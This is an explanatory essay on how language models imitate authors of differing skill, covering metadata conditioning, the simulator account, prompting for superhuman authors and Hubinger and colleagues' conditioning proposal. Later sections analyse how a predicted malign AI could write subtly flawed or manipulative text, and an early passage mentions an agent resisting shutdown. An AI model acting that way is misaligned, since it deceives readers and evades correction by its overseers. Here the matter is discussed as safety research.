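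Real web pages come with a label of this sort, their address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address above each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training gave 55.7% after the same number of tokens and took 240 billion to reach 56.7%. The gain was the same when the researchers replaced each site's address with a random string, which still showed which documents belonged together. The gain therefore can't have come from associations with the names of sites like Wikipedia.

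Once a model has learned from such labels, an address in the prompt changes its answers. Gao and colleagues gave the same 1.6-billion-parameter model four question sets with no solved examples, adding either the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, or that of Factmonster, a trivia site:

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
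| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Factmonster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

This is closer to the test that the Codex experiment lacked, because the context contains no mistakes and only the implied source changes. The results fall in the order that the author mixture predicts. But a trivia site differs from a message board in format as well as accuracy, and its address indicates that a quiz question is coming, much as the translation prompts indicated GPT-3's task. The 4chan address also lowered scores by at most 2.9 points, a small drop if the model was answering as a typical poster there. Each result comes from a single training run.

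A model trained with labels can perform worse when they are missing. A model that Gao and colleagues trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, among models trained on artificial grammars, those trained with labels were worse than ordinary ones at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. A model that always receives labels during training gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from the text itself. Careless use of labels could therefore lower the level at which a model writes by default.

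*Steerable by Design* (2026) uses more detailed labels. It cuts educational web pages into short segments, runs them through Google's Gemma model, and records which of the model's internal features are active in each. It then uses these features as labels in the conditional pre-training of two models, with about 400 million and 3 billion parameters. Such labels could in principle separate a writer's expertise from the site where the writing appeared.

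### The highest label

In the earlier example of novices, competent writers and experts, the predictor's accuracy depends on what the labels record. If they record each author's group, a perfect predictor asked for an expert's reply is right 95% of the time, as the experts are. If they record whether each reply is correct, the same predictor asked for a correct reply is right every time. It then outscores even the experts by leaving out the authors' mistakes, without any knowledge that the authors lacked.

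That advantage ends at questions that nobody in the data answered correctly. No reply to such a question has the top label, so what the model writes when someone asks for a top-labelled reply depends on how it generalises, as it does when someone asks the Decision Transformer for a record score. A superintelligent predictor might generalise very well, having learned what makes a reply correct and applying that to questions no human author in its data could answer. But it might equally have learned what the best human replies look like. The two would be hard to tell apart in training because they fit the labelled data about equally well. Labels can therefore raise the default level towards that of the best labelled text, but they don't guarantee anything beyond it. Describing a more capable author in words, which researchers tried in 2023, relies on the same kind of generalisation.

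The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right. The AlphaCode researchers took 50 problems that a smaller model had apparently solved and checked one accepted program for each. Of these programs, 62% were wrong even though they had passed every available test. Adding many more tests reduced that share to 4%. If the original tests had supplied the training labels, a perfect predictor asked for a correct program would have written one that passes those weak tests but may be wrong.

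## 2022–2023: The simulator account and the dispute over human-written data

Without quality labels, the prompt has to select which author the model imitates, as heavy users of GPT-3 learned by trial and error. In September 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer who had been working at the AI safety company Conjecture, generalized from this experience in the essay *Simulators*. According to its account, a very capable predictor should write at a weak persona's level when simulating one. *Simulators* is less clear about the upper limit on ability, and in 2023 a dispute followed over whether a model that learns from human writing can become more capable than the people who wrote it.

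### The laws and the characters

janus's term "simulator" covers any model that has learned to predict its data, whatever its architecture. janus compares the way such a model generates text, one token after another, to physics. The laws of physics govern how any situation develops from one moment to the next. In the comparison, the network is the laws, the text so far is the state of the world, and authors and characters are things that exist in that world for a time. janus calls them simulacra, which is another word for personas.

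janus thought researchers were making a mistake when they gave GPT-3 a test in one format and treated the score as the network's own, because they had measured only one of a vast number of personas that might have attempted the test. This is like concluding that the laws of physics are bad at maths because a student failed an exam, when the same laws also govern students who pass. The analogy is too generous to the network in one respect, since physics certainly allows for better students, but a network's rules are a learned approximation and sometimes can't produce a persona that does better.

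janus argues that GPT is neither an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, nor an oracle, which tries to give true answers. Writers on AI safety had mostly thought of future systems as one or the other. An agent that valued accurate prediction might try to make its future text easier to predict, or to stop people from turning it off. Pre-training gives a network no incentive to do this, because the network generates no text during pre-training and the loss does not depend on what its predictions cause. The network will also continue a character with one goal as readily as a character with the opposite goal. Agents with plans and beliefs appear in the text, but they vanish when the scene changes. GPT is a poor fit for an oracle because the loss rewards realistic continuations, and a realistic answer to a question is often wrong. The continuation may not answer the question at all, since one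 question in a document can lead to another.

janus states the relation between predictor and persona as the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and "with any degree of optimality (bounded above but not below by the model's power)". The name refers to an older thesis that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The words in brackets are the important ones for ability. A more powerful predictor can support more able personas, but its power does nothing to raise the ability of the least able ones. The thesis concerns what a predictor can simulate, so it leaves open which persona a given prompt will produce. It also assumes, as janus acknowledges, that training really does produce a network that fits the prediction objective.

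That assumption is safest for base models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models post-trained on human feedback consistently predict text worse than the base models they came from. Marks and colleagues restated the simulator account for post-trained models in 2026.

### Asking for a smarter author

*Simulators* includes an anecdote about a user who had trouble getting a language model to answer a question correctly. When the user told the model to simulate a very smart version of itself, it answered correctly on its first try. According to janus, the plain question called for a likely continuation of a text containing that question, while the new prompt called for a text in which a very smart AI answers it.

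This is one case, which people repeated because it worked. Nobody reports how often another attempt with the original prompt would have succeeded. In the earlier example with three groups of writers, a second reply to the same bare question would be right almost 38% of the time by chance.

Introducing a clever character can also fail. In a transcript from 2020, a user had GPT-3 play the physicist Stephen Hawking, described in the prompt as a very smart man who answers correctly. When asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, it answered eight. GPT-3 then wrote the user's next line, in which the user politely corrected Hawking and gave the answer as three. The wrong answer was therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 couldn't do the sum, although the correct one may have been a lucky guess.

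### Author types inside a small network

The physics comparison doesn't explain how a network keeps track of who is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a small example that makes this easy to check. An imaginary encyclopedia has three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them without telling it who wrote each one.

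A network that learned only how common each statement was would have mixed up the authors' beliefs. Of the articles that Andreas's network generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and 36% only with a type O author, close to the equal shares in the data. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. The state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A statements 89% of the time.

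So at least one network represented the type of author and used that representation, which could not have been established from its behaviour alone. But the authors in this example differ in what they believe, and none of them is trying to solve a problem, so it remains an open question whether a large network represents a writer's skill in the same way.

Andreas also gives an example from a post-trained version of GPT-3, in which a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model has Pat predict that the two will fall at the same rate. When it describes Pat as someone who has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the narrator then explains why this is wrong. The narrator's explanation shows that the model had the right answer available even though it gave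 Pat the wrong one. A text written entirely by Pat would contain only the mistake.

The evidence is weaker for truthfulness. Andreas cites the helpful prompt's effect on TruthfulQA as a sign that models can distinguish true answers from false ones and give the true ones when the prompt describes a truthful author. But that prompt mostly made GPT-3's answers more cautious and added few correct ones.

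### Selecting a persona and running it

*Implications of simulators*, a later essay by another writer, divides a simulator into two parts. A "selector" determines which persona to simulate, and the "infrastructure" holds the facts and skills that many personas need. The division is conceptual, so the two parts need not be in different places in the network.

The essay's main evidence is research that found a pattern in models' internal activity corresponding to whether a statement is true. Reading this pattern gave more accurate answers than asking the models directly. The essay infers that the infrastructure had computed the truth but the selector had caused it to simulate somebody ill-informed. This is plausible, but the pattern might instead track what a well-informed author would say. Questions that such authors get right can't distinguish these explanations, but questions that no author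 can answer would, and those are the ones that matter for the ceiling.

The essay also reports a small experiment on the selector. GPT-3 continued a story about a board meeting in which a board member called Joe had done something either ordinary, such as suggesting a loan, or bizarre, such as declaring his love for the tax inspector at the door. It left the story in 2 of 50 runs after the ordinary action, for example to tell jokes, and left the story or broke its style in 20 of 50 runs after the bizarre one. The improbable context seems to have made GPT-3 assign more probability to other kinds of document. A prompt that describes a very unusual author could have the same effect.

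### A better predictor of mistakes

What the account implies about weak personas follows from the loss. Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 comes out as 2/5 instead of 5/6. The context contains several of the pupil's earlier sums. On the next one, the pupil writes 2/5 with probability 90%, the right answer with probability 5% and something else with probability 5%. Three predictors of increasing ability might assign these probabilities:

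| Predictor | Right answer (5/6) | Pupil's usual answer (2/5) | Anything else | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't add fractions | 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.20 |
| Can add fractions, barely notices the pupil's habit | 60% | 15% | 25% | 1.80 |
| Can add fractions, recognises the habit | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.39 |

The loss falls at each step, but the share of right answers rises from 10% to 60% and then drops to 5%. The third predictor has learned the most about fractions but writes the worst maths in this context, because it uses that knowledge to identify the pupil's mistake. A superintelligent predictor could improve on it only by matching the pupil's 5%, 90% and 5% in more situations, so its greater competence would not make the written maths any better.

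At a temperature near zero, the third predictor writes 2/5 every time. Sampling at a low temperature therefore makes a novice with a firmly held misconception look worse than the real person, though it may make one who makes random slips look better.

A real network will imitate a weak author only up to a point. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty procedure, but nobody can predict exactly when a random slip will happen. Kulveit also points out that a network has limited capacity, and modelling one person's errors in detail would often waste it. Common misconceptions are worth learning because they occur in so many documents, but one forum user's peculiar mistakes are not, unless the network is so capable that it can infer them from a few lines.

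That inference would also make a very capable predictor harder to fool. If a novice poses as an expert in a prompt, an ordinary model may continue the text as an expert would. A more capable model may put more weight on the possibility that a novice wrote the prompt, based on its phrasing.

### Does the word "simulator" add anything?

The example of the pupil relies only on the loss and the author's habits, so it doesn't need the word "simulator". A reviewer of janus's essay on the forum LessWrong thinks the word is misleading. Simulating a system means developing it forward step by step, and the reviewer doubts that GPT does this internally. For example, some web pages give a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the original text. The person who made the page started with the text, computed the hash and pasted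 the hash first. Stepping through that person's actions in the order of the page would not help predict the text. The reviewer says that if janus means only that the text grows one token at a time, then almost anything that runs in steps is a simulator, including AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that chooses moves in board games by looking ahead through possible games.

Defenders reply that janus makes no claim about the inside of the network. Each step of the simulation adds one token, and the network is the rule for taking that step. They also think the comparison with AlphaZero shows what is distinctive about text predictors. If AlphaZero were given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, it would not continue in his style, because its training rewards only moves that win. The defender who gives this example concedes that "simulator" is no more accurate than "next-token predictor",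 but values it as shorthand that reminds people, for instance, that whether GPT knows a fact depends on the prompt.

As a description of behaviour, then, the word adds only convenience. What happens inside the network could still affect how well it plays weak personas. One network might run the pupil's faulty procedure directly and arrive at 2/5. Another might solve the problem correctly and then adjust the answer to suit the character, roughly as the reviewer thinks human actors do. The second network would sometimes adjust too little, making its weak personas too capable. This would fit the report by Kang and colleagues that base models make typical human errors less often than people do, but so would a network that was unsure who was writing or one that hadn't learned the error.

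### Text that is easier to write than to predict

janus rejects the idea that a model which copies behaviour can't exceed the people it copies, and cites the Decision Transformer, which learned from random play, as a counterexample. It is not a very strong one, because a network that copied only the successful random runs did just as well on the test with the key and the door. janus's more general reason is that a predictor learns from all its data together, and the regularities in the whole collection may amount to more than any one author knew.

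In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, gave a more precise argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He was answering people who thought a model trained on human text would never need an ability that people lack. He asks readers to imagine a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a line by multiplying 83 by 97 and putting the product, 8,051, first. To predict the rest of the line, the model has to factor 8,051. This is easy with small numbers, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do it in a reasonable time when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

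Factoring the product would reduce a predictor's loss on the ten-digit prime that comes next from about 20 nats to almost zero. The higher figure is for a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over the roughly 404 million ten-digit primes. The author never factored anything, so in this case the loss rewards an ability that the author didn't need and may not have had.

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that producing a typical example of something can be much easier than predicting a particular one. Someone making up nonsense words can write anything, but a predictor has to guess which nonsense that person will choose. Similarly, he argues that an actress who knows a person well enough to reproduce their mistakes on stage is not as error-prone as that person.

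*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay about a hypothetical future GPT, reaches a similar conclusion using chess. If the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, a predictor has to play at Stockfish's level to predict the moves well, even though people put those games online. The essay suggests thinking of the internet as written by the whole universe, with people as the part that touches the keyboard. Yudkowsky and a reader of the essay both give the results sections of scientific papers as another example. The researchers had to run the experiment because they couldn't be sure of the outcome, but the predictor has to guess it from the description of the method.

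These examples support different claims about the ceiling on a predictor's ability. The engine in the chess games is an author in the broad sense, so a predictor that matches it exceeds every human author but not the best author in its data. Researchers later trained models directly on chess-engine output. Only the prime numbers and the experiments suggest a ceiling above the best author of any kind, because a good predictor would need an ability that none of the authors used when they wrote the text.

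### A task without an upper limit

Kulveit agrees that learning from human text doesn't cap a model at human ability, but he thinks Yudkowsky's argument for this is poor. Yudkowsky calls it a mathematical truth that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit replies that human brains also work partly by predicting their sensory input, and that this task is just as open-ended. He gives the example of a friend who analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the Higgs boson paper. Predicting what would appear on the friend's screen meant predicting the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions. Kulveit argues that, in the limit, both tasks require understanding everything that anyone could understand.

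A task's lack of an upper limit is weak evidence about how far a particular learner will get. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but none succeed. Kulveit concludes that anyone comparing brains and networks has to look at how they are built and what resources they have.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only the narrower claim that an actual human could not do GPT's task. Kulveit accepted this but thought it proved little, because a phone can store 50,000 random digits and a person can't, yet that doesn't make the person less capable overall. His objection seems right about the comparison between humans and GPT. But the examples still count against the claim that human-written data must impose a human limit, since the loss continues to fall beyond that point.

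The narrower claim has experimental support. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read part of a web page and guess the next token, then see the real token and guess the one after it. Over 18,530 guesses, the average participant was right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of pages, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

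Some of the gap may arise because models split text into tokens, so players had to guess fragments of words as well as whole ones. When the researchers counted only tokens that were complete words, the gap shrank considerably. The game also tested only the single best guess, whereas the training loss depends on the whole probability distribution. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two possible next tokens, one from the original page and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and gave the probability that each was real. Shlegeris and colleagues used these answers to estimate a human loss, which was higher than that of GPT-2 models with 117 million to 345 million parameters. They warn that people are bad at calibrating probabilities and that some players found the scoring confusing, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

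GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting text when it still wrote much less coherently than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give the right weight to all the plausible ones. Prediction also rewards broad knowledge, such as how common rare names are. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also raises the possibility of this gap between prediction and writing, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning. So a model can be superhuman at its training task without being close to a superintelligent predictor. The GPT-2 result supports Yudkowsky's claim about the difficulty of the task, but it gives little reason to expect that a model that predicts well can factor large numbers.

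### From the loss to the network

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* claims only that human authorship of the training data doesn't rule out superhuman chess, and allows that a given architecture might never learn it. There are at least two reasons why training might fail to produce an ability that the loss rewards.

A GPT-style network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Yudkowsky uses this to show how hard the task is, since a person may spend days on an essay and the network has to predict each token of it in a fixed number of steps. But the same limit restricts what the network can learn to do. Andreas notes that standard planning methods search through many branching possibilities, with no fixed limit on the number of steps, and that a network of fixed depth can't reproduce this in general. A model can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because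 it does another round of computation for every new token. In Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors, however, the first digit of the factor comes straight after the product, with no intermediate steps. For large enough numbers, the loss therefore rewards a calculation that, as far as anyone knows, the network can't do.

This limit can also make a model less capable than the people who wrote its training text. If a mathematician thought for a week and wrote down only the conclusion, the network has to reach that conclusion almost at once or give it a low probability. The network can do more computation when it simulates a persona who shows their working than when it simulates one who only states the answer, even if the two are supposed to be equally clever.

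The second reason is that such passages are rare. Suppose there is one line of this list for every billion tokens of training text. Factoring lowers the loss on that line by about 20, or 0.00000002 per token on average. Improving the loss on ordinary text from 2.000 to 1.998 is a reduction of 0.002 per token, which is 100,000 times as much. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce its loss far more by slightly improving its grammar or learning a few more facts about celebrities. If the same lines appear on many websites, it can also memorise them and never learn to factor. Chess games and results sections are more common than lists of factored numbers, so the argument from rarity is weaker for them, and it weakens further as networks grow and run out of easier improvements.

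Even if a network learned to factor, its ordinary writing wouldn't show it. When a forum user asks for the factors of a twenty-digit number and the next person tries to work them out by hand, that person will probably guess wrong or admit defeat, and a perfect predictor would write the same reply. To bring out the ability, a user would have to start a list in which products come before their factors. For factoring, this is simple once the user thinks of it.

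A user could write the methods section of a paper and let the predictor continue. If the experiment has a 70% chance of working, an ideal predictor reports success in 70% of its samples and failure in 30%. Each version is equally confident and detailed, so the user learns very little from reading one. The predictor's superior judgement is reflected in the 70% estimate, which the user can recover only by sampling many times or by looking at the probabilities directly. Even then, the figure is the chance that a published paper would report success, which may be higher than the chance that the experiment would work because failed experiments are less likely to get published.

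## 2023: Prompting for an author more capable than any in the data

A user who wants work better than any human has produced could describe it in the prompt, for example by writing the title page of a proof that no mathematician has found. A base model would continue the title page as a document rather than obey it as an order, and most documents with such extraordinary titles don't contain what the title describes.

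### A proof of a famous open problem

Suppose the prompt is the opening of a web page that claims to prove a famous open problem in mathematics. A few such pages come from people who have solved the problem. Far more come from cranks who believe in proofs that don't work, and some are fiction or jokes. To make the page look genuine, the user adds that leading experts have verified the proof. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how Bayes' rule then changes each group's share.

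| Kind of page | Share of such pages | Claims expert verification | Share after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 0.1% | 90% | 3% |
| Crank | 90% | 1% | 30% |
| Fiction | 9.9% | 20% | 67% |

The extra sentence makes a real solution thirty times more likely, but still only 3% likely. It mainly shifts probability from cranks to fiction writers. A real solver is 90 times as likely as a crank to report verification, but only 4.5 times as likely as a fiction writer, who can invent the experts. A second claim with the same ratios, independent of the first within each group, would raise real solutions to about 17% and fiction to about 81%. In practice it would probably do less, because a writer who invents one panel of admiring experts can easily invent another.

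Better evidence would be something a fiction writer is unlikely to include. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues discuss a page called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious work or an April Fools' joke. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.) They suggest adding observations that would rarely accompany a joke, such as the page still being up on other days, technical analysis of it on other sites, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. They think enough such observations would solve the problem.

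Even a predictor that puts all its probability on a genuine solution would have to work out the proof itself, because the training data don't contain one. If it can't, the best it can do is write something that resembles a proof.

In an informal trial, Hubinger and colleagues gave a post-trained version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote an introduction that announced a full solution and listed what the report would cover, but contained no actual solution. Hubinger and colleagues say this at least seems to be a real attempt, though they can't tell whether it was the model's best. The new heading clearly changed the kind of document, but there is no sign that it improved the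 ideas. The new heading also did not seem to work on the base model they tried.

### Flattering the character

By early 2023, many users were writing prompts that flattered the character who would answer their questions. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) is mainly about why a chatbot can turn into the opposite of the character its developers wanted, but it also explains why this flattery has limits. Nardo compares Alice, a smart, honest assistant with access to an online encyclopedia, with Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and a computer with unlimited power.

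Alice's description should help, because on the internet a character introduced in this way is more likely to give correct answers. Jane's should do harm, because no truthful narrator would describe a person like that, so the text is probably fiction, and a lot of fiction is bad. In bad films, characters who are called geniuses make stupid mistakes whenever the plot requires it. Nardo expects the model to simulate each woman as a mixture of a really smart character and a "Hollywood-smart" one, with more of the Hollywood kind in Jane. Jane would be more likely than Alice to invent a gadget in the story, but less likely to give a correct blueprint for it.

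A user might try to fix this by adding that the story is completely true. Nardo argues that this won't work, because that sentence is part of the same document, and a narrator who makes up Jane can also make up a promise of accuracy. The claim of verification in the maths example fails for the same reason, since no statement in a prompt is guaranteed to be true of the rest of it.

Nardo argues from how text predictors work and does not measure the two prompts against each other. The harm should appear only on questions that a fictional genius and a real expert would answer differently. Nardo's sample question is the capital of France, which even a film genius would probably get right. Researchers have since measured how more ordinary expert prompts affect chat models.

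A prompt can avoid Jane's problem by naming a real author. In May 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a talk called *State of GPT*, partly about how to use chat models effectively. In *Build Talk*, a discussion of it on OpenAI's forum, one listener concluded that people who want the best answer should ask for it, for instance by asking how a person with Richard Feynman's communication skills would teach the subject. Feynman was a physicist known for clear explanations, so the kind of text this prompt requests exists, whereas text by someone with an IQ of 9000 exists only in fiction.

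### Observations and their hidden causes

Hubinger and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a prompt can and can't specify. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write things, some of which reach the internet and then the training data. A prompt in effect tells the model that this camera has recorded certain words.

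They call this an observation conditional, to distinguish it from conditioning on a fact. With a real camera, someone could ask for a prediction given that the footage shows a diamond in a vault, but not given that the diamond is there, because a thief might have put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a user can condition on a page that announces a proof, but not on the proof being correct.

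The predictor's continuation then depends on the hidden causes that best explain the observation, which may not be the ones the user had in mind. Suppose a prompt mentions that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might put most weight on the explanation that he went home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might put more weight on an earthquake. The better-informed model's continuation would surprise a user who only wanted to relocate a character. In reply to a reader's question, Hubinger and colleagues say they don't expect networks to carry out this inference literally, and offer it as a way to think about the networks' predictions.

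The clearest example of how the inference can hide an ability is a prompt with a future date. A user might ask for a post dated 2050 from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If the model predicts the real future, it has to estimate what researchers will have discovered by then, and the post could be far better than anything available now. But all its training text came from the past, so it may consider it more likely that a present-day author is pretending to write in 2050. It would then write what that author would write, however much it could have worked out about the next few decades.

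Hubinger and colleagues conclude more generally that a model may be able to do a task at a superhuman level, but its predictions about the present will never show that ability if nobody today could plausibly do the task that well. Better wording of the prompt can't help much in that case.

### When the most plausible author is an AI

An AI could plausibly write something that no human could. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 most likely came from exceptional human players, while a sufficiently strong game in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. A prompt that implies extraordinary quality therefore raises the probability that the author is an AI rather than a human, and this effect grows as AI systems improve.

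The open-problem example can include this by adding a fourth group, very capable AIs, which start with a 0.01% chance of having written the page. The example assumes that such an AI could make the page and everything around it look however it liked, so no observation counts against it. After the claim of verification, the user adds independent technical reviews, which appear for 50% of real human solutions, 0.1% of crank pages and 0.5% of stories. Finally, the user adds that the same author settled three other famous problems that week, which has a 1% chance for each of the other groups. These numbers are also invented.

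| Kind of page | At the start | After the claim of verification | After the reviews | After three more problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real human solution | 0.1% | 3.0% | 68.4% | 4.3% |
| Crank | 89.99% | 30.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Fiction | 9.9% | 66.4% | 15.0% | 0.9% |
| Very capable AI | 0.01% | 0.3% | 15.2% | 94.7% |

The reviews make a real human solution the leading explanation, which the claim of verification couldn't do. The last addition requires more than a human could plausibly do, so an AI author becomes the leading explanation instead.

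In terms of ability alone, this need not be a failure. A page by an AI mathematician could contain a better proof than any person would write, so a prompt that implies an AI author might get work above the level of every human author. The predictor's own power would still limit the result, as in janus's thesis.

Hubinger and colleagues want to avoid having the predictor simulate AI authors, because they may be malign. If a prompt implies that somebody will publish a full solution to alignment within a year, the best explanation might be that a deceptive AI published a false solution to manipulate its readers, since humans are very unlikely to solve alignment that soon. The predictor doesn't need examples of such an AI in its training data. It only has to assign some probability to one existing, and that probability rises when the prompt describes something humans are unlikely to do. This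 could be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, because a human researcher who tried hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write would also be a bad source of advice.

The same possibility makes the author's ability a less reliable guide to the quality of the text. An AI with its own aims would write whatever served them, which might be a subtly flawed proof instead of its best one.

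Models had already shown some sign of predicting AI authors. Hubinger and colleagues had another version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and the article ended by saying that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author at the beginning instead, the model gave the name Sophia. The model's own prose may have made an AI author more probable by the end, or credits at the end may be more common in AI-written articles. They also note that post-training may have made the model more likely to call itself an AI. Two samples from one model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

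### Why a stronger request adds risk

If a malign AI would arrange any observation the user might ask for, the odds that one is behind the text are

odds after the prompt = odds before the prompt × 1 / P(observations | no malign AI)

Suppose the predictor starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI exists. If a prompt describes events that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening without the AI, that probability rises to about 9%. If the events had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it rises to about 91%. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that there is a floor on how unlikely a safe prompt can be, because the AI becomes the better explanation once the events are less likely than its existence. The floor is lower if the AI can't foresee exactly what users will ask for, since it would then sometimes fail to arrange the right observations.

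They use a model from earlier work by Lucassen and colleagues to weigh this against other dangers. Timeout risk is the danger of asking for too little, so that somebody else causes an AI catastrophe before the cautious user has achieved anything. Simulation risk is the danger of asking for too much and getting the output of a predicted malign AI. Non-simulation downside risk covers the remaining dangers. For example, the supposed predictor might be a deceptive agent, or the predicted humans could propose an unsafe plan.

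A bolder request can reduce timeout risk because it may produce a useful result sooner. But it gets more out of the predictor only by conditioning on something less likely, which always adds simulation risk. Hubinger and colleagues think that asking outright for a plan that removes all danger from AI would probably add too much simulation risk to be worthwhile.

One might wonder why anybody should predict humans solving a problem instead of having actual humans solve it. Let m be the predictor's initial probability that a malign AI exists, and c the chance that people solve the problem by themselves. If the prompt describes them succeeding, the probability that the solution really comes from people is

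(1 − m)c / ((1 − m)c + m)

With m at 1% and c at 10%, the chance of getting an honest solution is about 91%, much better than the 10% chance from waiting for people to succeed. With m at 50%, it falls to about 9%, slightly worse than waiting. If m stays at 1% but c drops to 0.1%, it is again about 9%. That is still far above 0.1%, but the other 91% of the time the user reads a text that an imagined malign AI wrote to manipulate them. The calculation assumes that no such AI exists in the real world and that an honest solution is always usable. Its result agrees with the conclusion Hubinger and colleagues draw from Lucassen and colleagues, that prediction has the advantage mainly when m is well below 50%.

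Predicted people also have an easier job than real ones, because they only have to write down what should be done, and the user can carry it out.

### More ability from human authors

Most of the method's value is supposed to come from predicting humans who are doing better than usual. For example, a model could predict a researcher who is in a good mood and slept well the night before. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the difference between a researcher's best and worst days is large, so a long run of best days could already be very helpful for criticising arguments, designing experiments and writing code. This does not require an author with superhuman abilities. A single good day is not unlikely, although an unbroken year of them would be unlikely.

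They call the upper end of this range the "max human" level. It covers any task that a group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. This is far above the default level, and above what most real projects achieve. Asking for something fully beyond any conceivable human society is unsafe, because it practically guarantees an AI author. They accept that the method therefore stops working at some point, and hope it will be enough to help align the more capable systems that come next.

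To get years of research from the predictor, the user has to give the predicted researchers years to work, and somebody in their world might build a dangerous AI in that time. The prompt could describe a world where this is less likely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue. Such a prompt can reduce the chance that someone builds an AI later, but it can't rule out one that already exists. It also creates a problem if the predictor considers the disaster very unlikely.

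Another idea is to predict one year of work, put the results in a new prompt and predict the next year. Each step makes the scenario less probable, since a year's research is harder to explain if it appears overnight. Hubinger and colleagues prefer separate predictions that each cover a different part of the problem. However, if each prediction has an independent 1% chance of coming from a malign AI, a hundred predictions should include about one such text. Separate predictions are therefore better suited to work that people can divide up than to a problem that needs one long line of thought.

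Letting the persona reason in steps gives the network more computation, and Hubinger and colleagues add that it also makes the author more likely to be a good reasoner. They see a serious problem with restricting the model to human reasoners, because a person would divide a problem into parts that suit people, while the network may be better at different parts. The network also uses some of its capacity to predict choices of synonym and layout that don't affect the result, but a prompt that fixes the style and format could free much of that capacity.

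Hubinger and colleagues propose deciding how much ability to ask for by writing a list of prompts that describe less and less likely situations, testing how well the model does with each, and stopping when it no longer improves, because going further would add risk without adding ability. A model trained with score labels, like the Decision Transformer, could allow finer steps, but it would also make it easy to request a score far above any in the data.

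The proposal makes sense for tasks with a reliable test, such as code. It is harder to follow for research that nobody can yet evaluate, which is where a very capable predictor would be most useful. A plateau may also mean either that the model has run out of ability or that the prompts have reached the limit of what their implied authors could do. In the second case, the model could be much more capable than its test results indicate.

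### How far the assumptions hold

The argument assumes that the predictor has an accurate model of the world, including what makes a document plausible. Hubinger and colleagues tested this informally by having a version of GPT-3.5 judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It missed obvious clues, accepting an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections in years without midterms and one about snow in New York dated July. A model like this is unlikely to work out that an impressive page must have an AI author. It might also more readily accept a flattering description of the author, because it would miss the signs that the description is absurd. A prompt that works on one model may therefore stop working on a more capable successor.

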